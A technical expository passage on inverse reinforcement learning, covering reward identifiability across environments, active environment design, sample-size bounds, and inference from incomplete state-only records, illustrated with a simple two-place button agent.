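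The environments needn't differ much. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares in which every move had some probability of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square. It was enough to observe one expert when this probability was 40% and another when it was 20%. They also generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35.

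A matrix with the right rank can still be of little practical use. Suppose that instead of swapping the buttons, somebody makes each one do the other's job 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, but an agent that cares only about place would now press button 1 at A 79.6% of the time, while one that likes its buttons would still press it 80% of the time. The observer would need about 30,000 presses at A before this difference reached twice the standard error. After a full swap, the observer would need only a few dozen presses to tell the two agents apart.

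Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. In each environment, the changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. The measure uses the principal angles between the two environments' spaces, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes. The first angle is always zero, because behaviour never reveals a constant added to the reward. The larger the second angle, the better a reward learned from two experts transfers to a new environment. For the two-place agent, the second angle is 53 degrees after the full swap and about half a degree when the buttons fail 1% of the time.

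### Two discount factors

The second environment can have the same dynamics as the first if the agent's patience, measured by its discount factor, differs. Greater patience changes the behaviour of an agent that cares about where it is, but not of one that likes pressing particular buttons. Cao and colleagues tested this with a randomly generated reward for ten states and five actions. From a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

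Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough if and only if the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked on top of each other, have rank n − 1. The same condition makes a state-only reward identifiable from one agent. An observer who also sees behaviour under a second discount factor can therefore drop the assumption that the reward depends only on states, without requiring anything more of the environment.

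It is less clear where a second discount factor would come from. Two people may differ in patience, but then they probably differ in what they want too. An experimenter could instead end each trial with some probability after every step, as long as the agent knows about this rule. If the probability is 50%, a reward one step away is half as likely to arrive, which has the same effect as halving the discount factor.

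### Weather and other things the agent can't influence

Some parts of an agent's reward stay hidden however many environments the observer watches it in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous variables, whose next value depends only on their present value and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The weather is such a variable for a bee. Suppose the bee gets an extra reward of 5 whenever the sun shines, whatever it is doing. It cannot make the sun shine, so the extra reward never gives it a reason to choose one action over another. This is also true in wetter or windier climates, so watching the bee there will not reveal whether it enjoys sunshine.

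The observer can still learn how the weather changes the bee's preferences between actions, such as that it dislikes flying in the rain more than sitting in the rain. Only the part of the reward that depends on the weather alone remains unknown, and predicting the bee's behaviour doesn't require it as long as the bee can't control the weather. Prediction would require it in a greenhouse with a sunny room and a shaded one, because the bee could then choose its weather.

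Full identification is therefore more than an observer needs in order to predict behaviour in a given new environment. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits the first two environments also produces the right policy in a third. Their answer again compares ranks. Let M₁₂ be the matrix for the first two environments and M₁₂₃ the matrix for all three. Transfer is guaranteed if and only if

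rank(M₁₂₃) = rank(M₁₂) + n.

The third environment adds n unknown values, one for each state. If the rank also rises by n, the new equations only determine those values. The observer would then learn nothing new about the reward by watching an agent in the third environment, so the observer can already predict what the agent will do there. When the rank condition fails, at least one reward fits both observed environments but gives a worse policy in the third.

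Rolland and colleagues tested the condition in a windy version of the grid, with 400 states, where the wind pushes the agent one extra square. Each expert was used to a different distribution of winds. Adding experts narrowed down the reward until there were four, and a fifth did not narrow it further. The recovered reward was still wrong, but a policy trained on it for a new wind distribution matched the one trained on the true reward. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

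In their second example, from economics, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons it cannot control. Two environments with productivity shocks of different sizes (standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04) gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed for identification. The condition for transfer nevertheless held for a third environment with much larger shocks (0.6). Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. With only three weights to find, the same two environments determined the reward exactly, without even an unknown added constant, because no combination of these three features is the same in every state. This approach requires the observer to know in advance which features the firm's reward depends on.

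### Perfectly optimal agents

A perfect optimiser makes no mistakes that could reveal more about its reward, so the observer has to create situations in which its choices are informative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who studies a mouse and can rearrange its maze. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer sees the mouse's full policy in each environment.

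Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from how the reward is written down. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in scale and by an added constant, so they describe the same preferences. No experiment can remove this kind of ambiguity. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards with different implications produce the same policy in the environments tried so far. An observer who can impose any dynamics on the states can eliminate it completely. Amin and Singh exclude the agent that is indifferent to everything, since it could behave like any other agent.

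The first of the method's two stages finds the agent's best and worst states. The observer sorts the states into pairs and gives the agent the same choice in each pair as the two-place agent faces, with one action to stay and another to move to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other. One experiment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With n states, finding the best one takes about log₂ n experiments, and finding the worst takes a similar number.

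In the second stage, the best and worst states become traps that the agent can't leave. In every other state, it can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Whichever option it chooses is worth at least as much to it as the other. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for α finds the point where the agent switches, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Each state can have its own gamble in the same experiment, so the total number of experiments over both stages grows only like log(n/ε), where n is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,024 states and an error of about 0.001, some 30 experiments are enough.

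If an agent makes no mistakes and chooses between only two places, A and B, observing it in one environment is enough to find its rewards. Its behaviour shows that A is better, so A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0 on Amin and Singh's scale. With a third place, C, the observer would need the gambles to find out where C's reward lies between those two.

Experimenters can't give a real animal any action they like, such as one that sends a mouse to the far corner of its cage with a probability of 30%. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who has to choose from a fixed list of environments. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, and their greedy algorithm picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards if the agent gave its least informative response. This works well because an experiment never rules out more after other experiments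 than it would have before them. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with N experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that reduction in at most N ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume. Coming within 1% of V therefore takes at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

They tried this on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the observer could only add and remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Moving walls changes the distance to each reward, so the agent has to trade off reward against distance. With their discount factor of 0.8, if an agent walks 4 steps to one square instead of 11 to another, and no square on the way has a reward, then the nearer square's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the farther one's.

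Using a single maze left an error of more than 5 on at least one square, even with the best of many mazes and settings. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 when the mazes were chosen greedily and 0.97 when they were chosen at random. Greedy choice had reached about 0.97 after 16 mazes. An error of that size is about as large as the five small rewards, so random mazes left some doubt about whether those rewards existed.

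### Choosing environments on a budget

Ruling out as many rewards as possible can waste effort, because some differences between rewards would never affect what the agent does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select environments by how much the remaining uncertainty about the reward would hurt performance. For each candidate environment, their algorithm searches for the policy with the smallest expected loss, compared with an agent that knows the true reward. The expectation is taken over the observer's probability distribution over rewards. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this smallest loss is largest.

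Suppose the observer has watched the two-place agent in the original environment and thinks it equally likely that the agent likes its buttons or cares about place. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour there, so not knowing which is right does no harm. With the buttons swapped, no policy is optimal for both rewards, so the algorithm would choose that environment.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze that has three goal squares and some lava. If the maze is fixed, the expert walks to the nearest goal every time, so the observer never learns about the other two. After three mazes chosen one after the other, the algorithm had located all three goals and most of the lava. If the expected loss falls to zero in every available environment, the average of the remaining rewards is guaranteed to give an optimal policy in all of them. They did not prove a bound on how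 many demonstrations this takes.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives such a bound for a softmax expert with a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In the warm-up phase, its algorithm goes through the available environments in turn, because there is not yet enough information about the reward to tell which of them are informative. In the active phase, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a change in each part of the reward. It then picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts it has the least information about.

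After n rounds (n here counts rounds, not states), the loss in the worst of the available environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The estimated weights improve more slowly, with errors that shrink like 1/√n. The loss falls faster because, near the optimum, a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. After that, the number of independent directions in which the environments can reveal the reward is what matters. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, an observer who keeps taking them in turn uses 99% of the demonstrations on the others.

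The bound has an additional term for environments that are not on the list. This term covers anything the new environment depends on that none of the listed ones reveal. Collecting more demonstrations does not reduce it, so the only way to shrink it is to choose a better list of environments.

Villin and colleagues compared the methods on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In some sets, all the environments differed from each other by a similar amount. In others, a few were unusual and the rest resembled each other. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

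| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two-phase algorithm | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly diverse sets, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when some environments were redundant. In the two bottom rows, a reward learned in one environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, which does not fit the claim that rewards transfer better than policies.

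The largest reduction in demonstrations came from a set of 100 random mazes with 49 squares each. Active choice reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, hence the claim that it needs up to five times fewer. But the version that achieved this skipped the warm-up, and the 1/n guarantee does not cover it. The two-phase algorithm, which used a third of its budget on the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

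Villin and colleagues' active rule often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. A softmax expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it an advantage that their older rule generally avoids impossible environments, because misjudging the reward there cannot lead to any loss. The active rule got better results with simulated experts, but the older rule looks safer with people. A person who finds every exit blocked might give up, get annoyed or start testing the walls, and the algorithm would treat all of this as evidence of which squares they like.

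### Does the reward stay the same?

All these results assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment, which can partly be tested. Cao and colleagues prove that, for two sufficiently different environments, either no shared reward fits the behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant. In the two-place example, the left-hand sides of the first and third equations have the same sum as those of the second and fourth, so the right-hand sides must too. After the swap, this agent must therefore press button 1 at A exactly as often as button 2 at B if one reward is to fit both environments. If it pressed button 1 at A 20% of the time and at B 50% of the time, no reward could explain its behaviour in both.

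Larger problems provide more such checks. With n states, k actions and a matrix of full rank 2n − 1, there are nk − 2n + 1 checks, or 301 for a grid of 100 squares with five actions. When a check fails, the observer can't tell from it what went wrong. The reward may have changed, the agent may have become more careless or more patient, or the transition model may contain errors.

Passing the check is weaker evidence. Suppose the rewiring makes A half as attractive, so the gap between the places falls from 2.77 to 1.39. The agent then presses button 2 at A and button 1 at B 67% of the time. These frequencies pass the check, and the equations return a single reward for both environments, in which the reward for button 1 is 0.35 higher than for button 2 at A and 0.35 lower at B. The agent has no such preference between the buttons, so the method has misattributed the change in how attractive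 A is.

An observer who suspects that the reward changes between environments could let it depend on the environment, for example by assuming the bee has one reward on calm days and another on windy ones. But if each environment has its own reward, the original equation no longer has to hold, and the observer has two separate problems, each as ambiguous as before. The observer could instead let only some features of the reward vary, such as the effort of flying, and keep the others fixed, but would then need an independent reason to decide which ones vary.

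Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent while its environment changes over time, which at least avoids assuming that two different people want the same things. The experiments by Cao, Rolland, Amin and Villin and their colleagues can't show how often a real agent's reward stays the same, since they all used simulated agents whose reward the researchers kept fixed. The agent also has to know that its environment has changed. A two-place agent that cares only about place but hasn't noticed the swap will go on pressing button 1 at A and button 2 at B 80% of the time. It will pass the check, and solving the equations will wrongly attribute its behaviour to a preference for those buttons.

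## How much behaviour must be recorded, and in which states?

A real record of behaviour is finite, so the observer has to estimate the policy before inferring a reward from it. The simplest estimate of π(a | s) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, divided by the number of times it was in s. If the two-place agent has been at A 25 times and pressed button 1 on 20 of those times, the estimate is 80%.

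Another 25 visits would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error of a proportion p after n visits is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, so an estimate of 72% or 88% would not be unusual.

The reward depends on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because at a temperature of 1 they equal the difference in Q between the two buttons. The observer estimates them at 1.39, with a standard error of approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.5. If the agent cares only about place, the gap between the rewards at A and B is the log-odds divided by the discount factor, since the choice of button only affects where the agent will be one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the estimated gap is 2.77, with a standard error of 1. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.7, so after 25 visits the observer can tell that the agent prefers A, but not how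 strongly. Reducing the gap's standard error to 0.1 would take 2,500 visits.

Inferring a less patient agent's rewards takes a longer record. If the gap were still 2.77 but the discount factor were 0.1, the agent would press button 1 at A only 57% of the time, and an estimate of the gap from 25 visits would have a standard error of 4.

### Rare actions

A few visits to a state show which button the agent prefers, but the strength of the preference depends on how often it presses the other button. If that rate falls from 1% to 0.1% of visits, the log-odds of pressing the preferred button rise by 2.3, whereas a change of the same 0.9 percentage points starting from 50% alters them by only 0.04. The variance of the estimated log-odds is roughly one divided by the number of presses of button 1, plus one divided by the number of presses of button 2. After 20 presses of one and 5 of the other,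 that is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so four-fifths of the variance comes from the five rarer presses. An agent that presses the less-preferred button on 1% of its visits has to be in a state about 400 times before the standard error of the log-odds falls to 0.5.

In a short record, a rare action may not appear. The two-place agent spends 80% of its time at A, so a record with 25 visits to A contains only about six to B. There is a 26% chance that the agent never presses button 1 in those six visits. If it never does, estimating the button's probability by counting presses gives zero, which would imply that pressing it is infinitely bad.

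Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by raising every estimated probability below a chosen threshold to that threshold. Six visits with the same action each time then give log-odds of 3.0 with a threshold of 5% and 4.6 with a threshold of 1%, while the true value is 1.39. When an action is missing from the record, the threshold therefore determines the inferred strength of the preference. The guarantee that Lazzati and Metelli prove holds only if every action's true probability is at least the threshold, which the observer cannot confirm for a missing action.

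### States the agent never visits

A longer record eventually includes every action a softmax agent can take in the states it visits, but it doesn't help with states the agent cannot reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of what remains unknown. They consider a softmax agent that starts from a fixed distribution of states and acts for a fixed number of steps. Adding h to its reward leaves the distribution of its trajectories unchanged if and only if

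hₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψₜ₊₁(s′) + nₜ(s, a), summed over all next states s′.

The ψ terms are potential shaping, with a potential that can differ from step to step and is zero after the last step. The term n can be any function that is zero, with probability 1, at every state and action the agent encounters. Cao and colleagues' result had no n term because it assumed that the observer knew the policy in every state. Even infinitely many trajectories show the policy only in the states the agent visits.

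Suppose there is a third place, C, that neither button leads to. The agent would behave the same whether the reward there was 0 or 1,000. If somebody later builds a door to C, the observer can't predict whether the agent will use it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a softmax agent has the same set of possible trajectories under every reward, because it gives every action some probability. The states it cannot reach therefore depend only on the starting point and the dynamics. The observer can work out which states these are before recording anything, and can start the agent somewhere else if they matter.

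A perfectly optimal agent leaves larger gaps in the recorded behaviour. If the optimal two-place agent starts at A, it never goes to B. Because it could have gone there, its absence is still informative, but it shows only that B is no better than A.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features can fill some of these gaps. An observer who has learned how a bee weighs nectar against distance can apply the weights to flowers the bee has never visited. This works only if the visited flowers differ in every feature that matters. If none of them had a spider on it, the observer can't determine the weight for spiders from the record.

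### One long record or many short ones

A thousand consecutive steps and a hundred separate trajectories of ten steps contain the same number of actions, but they can cover the states very differently. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a single long record. Their bound depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the agent's state hardly depends on where it started. With a mixing time of τ, a record of N steps provides about as much information as N/τ independent observations.

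The two-place agent mixes as fast as possible because its next place is A with probability 0.8 wherever it is now, so the observer loses nothing by recording its presses in a row. If an agent instead stays where it is 99% of the time, its choices at A are still independent draws from its policy, and the observer learns as much as usual from each of them. But if that agent starts at A, there is a 37% chance that a record of 100 steps contains no visit to B.

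Traps make this worse. Once the flawless two-place agent reaches A, it stays there, so a million-step record that starts at B contains only one observation at B. Each restart at B would add another.

Short trajectories have the opposite problem, because they may end before the agent reaches a distant state. Lazzati and Metelli therefore require trajectories to have at least as many steps as there are states. They also note that longer trajectories are more likely to reach rare states but require more recorded steps. For the two-place agent starting at A, a two-step trajectory has a 20% chance of including B, so an average of 10 steps must be recorded for each one that does. That average falls to about 8.2 with four-step trajectories and rises to about 11.5 with ten-step ones. This calculation counts only the first visit in each trajectory, as Lazzati and Metelli do to simplify their proof.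 In practice they recommend counting every visit, which makes longer trajectories more worthwhile.

The observer also has to know whether a trajectory ended because the task was over or because the recording stopped. An agent that cares only about place is indifferent between the buttons on the last press before a known deadline. If only the recording stops, the agent still presses button 1 at A 80% of the time on the last recorded press. An observer who mistakes the end of the recording for a deadline will conclude that the agent likes button 1. For the same reason, pieces cut from one long record can't be treated as separate short tasks.

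### Which error does a bound limit?

Several authors have proved how quickly errors shrink as more behaviour is recorded, but they measure different errors. Each result in the table assumes a softmax agent with a known temperature. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work | Record | Error that the bound limits | How it shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazzati and Metelli | N separate trajectories | Largest error in any entry of the average feasible reward | 1/√N, more slowly if some states or actions are rare |
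| Belomestny and colleagues | One record of N steps | Squared distance from the smallest feasible reward, averaged over the agent's visits | τ/N |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | n separate trajectories | Squared error in d feature weights, scaled by their effect on behaviour | d/n in deterministic environments |

The target of Lazzati and Metelli's bound is the centroid, which for a softmax agent is the logarithm of the policy. With S states and k actions, the largest error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

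N ≥ 16 log²(4Sk/δ) / (p ε² π_min).

Here p is the probability that a trajectory visits the hardest-to-reach state at least once, and π_min is the threshold. For ten-step trajectories of the two-place agent starting at A, p is 0.87. With a threshold of 0.1, an error of at most 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 25,000 trajectories. A direct calculation for this agent gives a little over 100. The formula's figure is therefore far too high for planning a study of such a simple agent, but the formula shows how the requirement grows. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of trajectories needed, and halving p doubles it.

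Learning from a perfectly optimal agent takes far fewer trajectories, because one visit to a state shows what the agent does there. Lazzati and Metelli can recover its centroid exactly from only log(S/δ)/p trajectories, where S now counts the states the agent visits.

They also translate the error in the reward into an error in value. In a new environment, the best achievable value under the estimated centroid differs from the best achievable value under the exact centroid by at most ε/(1 − γ). For the two-place agent, an error of 0.5 gives a bound of 1. But the centroid isn't the agent's own reward, so even an exact centroid doesn't guarantee a good forecast of what the agent will do in the new environment.

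Belomestny and colleagues also estimate the policy first, then choose the reward in the feasible set with the smallest average square, weighting each pair of state and action by how often it occurs. For the two-place agent, this gives 0.33 for button 1 and −0.78 for button 2 at A, and −1.33 and −0.22 at B. After the swap, an agent with this reward would press button 1 at A 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the agent that likes its buttons and 20% for the one that cares about place. A longer record therefore makes the estimate of this reward more precise, but the reward may still not be the one the agent has.

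Rare actions affect this bound much less. If α is the lowest probability that the estimated policies may give any action, the bound grows with powers of log(1/α), whereas the number of trajectories in Lazzati and Metelli's formula grows with 1/π_min. The difference arises mostly because this bound applies to an average over the agent's visits, which gives little weight to an error in a state the agent rarely enters. Such an error could matter a lot if the reward is later used in an environment where that state is common.

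The rate of τ/N applies when a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy. When the state consists of continuous measurements and the observer knows only that Q varies smoothly with them, Belomestny and colleagues obtain a slower rate, which slows further as the number of measurements grows. If Q has one degree of smoothness (roughly, the difference in Q between two states is at most proportional to the distance between them), halving the squared error takes about four times as much data with two measurements and 16 times as much with six. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better, even if the observer knows the correct potential.

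Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a reward with known features, the amount of behaviour needed depends more on the number of weights than on the number of states. A reward built from three features has only three weights to estimate, however large the environment is. Their bound requires every combination of weights to have a visible effect on the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't require the agent to visit every state. The bound holds even if no weights fit the behaviour exactly, and the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights.

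The bound applies to a scaled error, which can be small even when a weight is poorly estimated. For the two-place agent, suppose the gap between the places is the only weight. Increasing the gap by 1 increases the log-odds by 0.5, so each press provides 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 units of information about it. After 25 presses, the squared error is about 1/(25 × 0.04) = 1, and multiplying by 0.04 gives a scaled error of 1/25. An agent that makes exceptions only 1% of the time, instead of 20%, has the same scaled error after 25 presses, but the standard error of its gap is about 4 instead of 1. The scaled error stays small because behaviour hardly responds to the gap when the preference is this strong. The scaled error is therefore the right measure for predicting behaviour in the same environment, but not for estimating the strength of the preference. The minimum number of trajectories that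 the bound requires is also higher when behaviour reveals little about a weight.

The same theorem limits how far the imitator's distribution of trajectories can be from the agent's, again at a rate of 1/n. This limits the loss in performance in the original environment, even under a test reward the observer doesn't know. Earlier bounds for this kind of method shrank only as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in deterministic environments, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

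Random transitions between states make the problem harder. One method compares the features the agent collected with those an optimal policy would collect on average. If a gust of wind blows a bee onto a rich flower, the nectar counts towards its total although the bee didn't choose it. Maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, avoids this noise, but its search can get stuck at a reward that isn't the best one. It is still an open question whether any method can be both fast to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

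The observer can instead estimate the whole feasible set of rewards. One way to measure the error is by the distance from any reward in one set to the nearest reward in the other. Suppose the observer estimates the two-place agent's 80% at A as 88% and gets B right. Every reward in the estimated set is then within 0.22 of a truly feasible one in all four entries, but the estimate of the place-only gap from the presses at A is wrong by 1.21. A small distance between the sets guarantees that the estimated set contains a good reward, but the observer can still choose a bad one.

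Belomestny and colleagues describe two branches of this work. In one, the observer has a generative model, which lets them sample what happens after any action in any state. In the other, the observer has only a fixed record and must assume that the record covers the relevant states. With a generative model, the observer can learn the dynamics without waiting for the agent to try each action, but they must still see the agent act in a state to learn what it would choose there.

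### Several agents, or one agent that changes

Pooling the records of several agents can fill gaps if the agents share a policy, since one agent may often visit states that another avoids. Kang defines the data as coming from a single expert policy, and the three bounds in the table also assume a single policy.

Suppose instead that the observer combines equally long records from two agents that care only about place. The first is the earlier agent, which prefers A. The second prefers B just as strongly, so it presses button 1 only 20% of the time at A and button 2 only 20% of the time at B. In the combined record, the frequency of button 1 is 68% at both places, rather than 50%, because each agent spends 80% of its time in the place it prefers and so contributes most of the observations there. At A, for example, the frequency is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

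The combined record looks like the work of one agent that likes pressing button 1 or staying where it is, though neither agent has either preference. An observer who had assumed that rewards depend only on places would notice a problem, because no such reward fits these frequencies. Allowing rewards for buttons as well gives a perfect fit, and a longer record then only makes the false preference look more certain. If the observer takes the preference to be for the button itself, they expect button 1 to be pressed at A 68% of the time after the buttons are swapped, but the pooled agents press it 32% of the time.

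Keeping the records separate solves the problem in this case. With 25 visits to A from each agent, the standard error is 8 percentage points for both, and frequencies of 80% and 20% are easy to tell apart. To distinguish 80% from 70%, with a difference twice its standard error, the observer needs about 150 visits to A from each agent.

A single agent whose reward changes halfway through the record, from preferring A to preferring B, produces the same 68%, and here no labels separate the two halves. The observer can divide the record into periods and compare them, but short periods give noisy estimates and long ones may mix different rewards. If the agent's frequency at A switches between 80% and 70% more often than about once every 150 visits, the observer can't reliably detect the individual changes.

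Many short records are more useful than one long one if the reward changes on a regular schedule. Suppose a bee looks for nectar in the morning and pollen in the afternoon. Thirty separate daily records give thirty examples of each hour, so the observer can estimate a different policy for each hour. Shehab and colleagues' methods for changing rewards need this kind of data because they start from a known policy at every step. One long record shows each moment only once, so the observer has to assume either that the reward stays the same for a while or that its changes repeat.

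## What if the record lacks actions or parts of the trajectory?

A video or a log of positions shows where an agent was but not which actions it took, and it often has gaps and errors. The observer must then reconstruct the behaviour before inferring a reward from it, or do both at once. We assume for now that the agent perceives its own situation perfectly, so only the observer's view is faulty.

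### Records of states only

For the two-place agent, a log of positions gives the same information as a full record of positions and actions. If the agent stays at A for one step, it pressed button 1, and if it moves from A to B, it pressed button 2. An observer who knows the transition model can infer the actions whenever transitions are deterministic and no two actions in a state lead to the same next state.

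When transitions are random, a single step may not reveal the action, but many steps can still reveal the policy. A long log gives the frequency of each next state, which is

p(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a.

The observer knows p from the log and P from the environment model, so each state gives a set of linear equations for the action probabilities. These equations have a single solution if no action's row of next-state probabilities is a weighted sum of the other actions' rows. This requires at least as many possible next states as actions.

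Suppose button 2 works only half the time, and the agent knows this but still presses button 1 at A and button 2 at B 80% of the time. It then moves from A to B 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and from B to A 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). An observer who knows the failure rate can double these figures to find how often the agent presses button 2, which is 20% of the time at A and 80% at B. If the agent cares only about place, its preference for A must be stronger than before, with a gap of 4.16 instead of 2.77, because pressing button 2 now makes less difference to where it ends up.

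The failures also make the estimates noisier. To match the precision of a record of presses, the observer needs 2.25 times as many visits to A and six times as many to B.

An observer who assumes that the button always works will conclude that the agent presses button 1 at A 90% of the time and button 2 at B 40% of the time. If the reward depends only on place, the log-odds of pressing the button that leads to A must be the same in both places. Here they are +2.20 at A and −0.41 at B, so the agent seems to prefer A when it is at A and B when it is at B. This contradiction shows the observer that something is wrong. The observer can also work out the failure rate, because the log-odds match only if the button works exactly half the time. But if the reward may depend on the buttons too, the wrong figures fit perfectly, and the agent seems to like staying where it is.

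Some actions leave no separate trace however long the log is. Add a third button that, like button 1, keeps the agent where it is. The log then shows only the total probability of pressing button 1 or button 3. For a softmax agent this is a smaller loss than it seems, because the observer can treat the two buttons as one action with the reward

τ log[exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₃/τ)],

where r₁ and r₃ are the unknown rewards for the two buttons in that state. Predictions of where the agent goes are unaffected as long as the two buttons continue to do the same thing. They can fail if somebody rewires only one of them.

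A third button that moves the agent half the time would make the agent's actions harder to infer, because its transition probabilities are the average of the other two buttons'. If the agent leaves A 20% of the time, it may be pressing button 2 in 20% of cases or the new button in 40%, and we can't tell which from the log.

With real video, the observer often has no transition model to start from. *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020) uses a robot's own experience, where the actions are recorded, to train a model that predicts an action from features of the situation before and after it. It then applies the model to video that has no recorded actions. The robot uses the predicted actions for ordinary reinforcement learning, but an observer could also use them to infer a reward.

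This works well if different actions have visibly different effects. Otherwise, the predictions depend partly on how often whoever supplied the training data chose each action. Suppose a robot tries the two buttons equally often, and button 2 still fails half the time. The robot has pressed button 2 in one third of the cases where it stays put, whereas the two-place agent has pressed it in two thirds of the cases where it stays put at B. Applying the robot's figure to the agent's log gives the estimate that the agent presses button 2 40% of the time at A and 60% at B, when the true rates are 20% and 80%.

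### Expectation maximisation

These estimates are wrong, but they are closer to the truth than the robot's even split, so the observer can use them to recalculate how often a failed press of button 2 explains why the agent stayed put, and then update the estimates. The second round gives 32.5% at A and 65.7% at B. After ten rounds the estimates are 20% and 78%, and they keep approaching 20% and 80%.

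This procedure is an example of expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current model to calculate the probability of each possible version of the missing data. The M-step then refits the model, treating those probabilities as if they were observed frequencies.

The same procedure can fill in missing states. If the camera misses one step between two sightings of the agent at A, the agent either stayed at A or went to B and came back. The first path has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the probability that the agent was at A during the missing step is 0.81 / 0.85, or about 95%.

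The observer does need to know that the step is missing. If a camera skips every other step and the observer doesn't notice, the agent seems to move from A to B 15% of the time and from B to A 60% of the time. Correcting for the faulty button would imply that the agent presses button 2 at B 120% of the time.

Gaps are most damaging when they always hide the same places. Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, warns against deleting hidden states from the model, because the agent may be collecting its rewards there. If an observer could see only A and deleted the other place from the model, the two-place agent would appear never to leave A.

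Bogert's method builds on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It looks for feature weights under which the model collects as much of each feature, on average, as the agent did. Among the distributions over trajectories that match these averages, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond the averages. When part of the trajectory is missing, the observer doesn't know what the agent's averages are. Bogert's algorithm, Hidden Data EM, estimates them as follows:

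1. It starts with random weights and computes the policy they imply.
2. In the E-step, it considers every way of completing each partial trajectory, and calculates the probability of each completion given the visible part and the current policy. It then averages the feature totals over all completions, using these probabilities.
3. In the M-step, it treats the averages as if someone had observed them and finds the weights that match them.
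4. It repeats the two steps until the weights stop changing.

The result can depend on the starting weights, so Bogert runs the algorithm several times and keeps the solution with the highest entropy. The number of completions grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With five hidden states and four actions, a gap of three steps has up to 8,000 completions and a gap of six has up to 64 million. For longer gaps, Bogert samples completions instead, by redrawing one missing state or action at a time given its neighbours. The probability of a missing action, for example, is proportional to

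π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

where s and s′ are the states before and after it. This is the calculation that assigned a failed press of button 2 to two thirds of the agent's stays at B.

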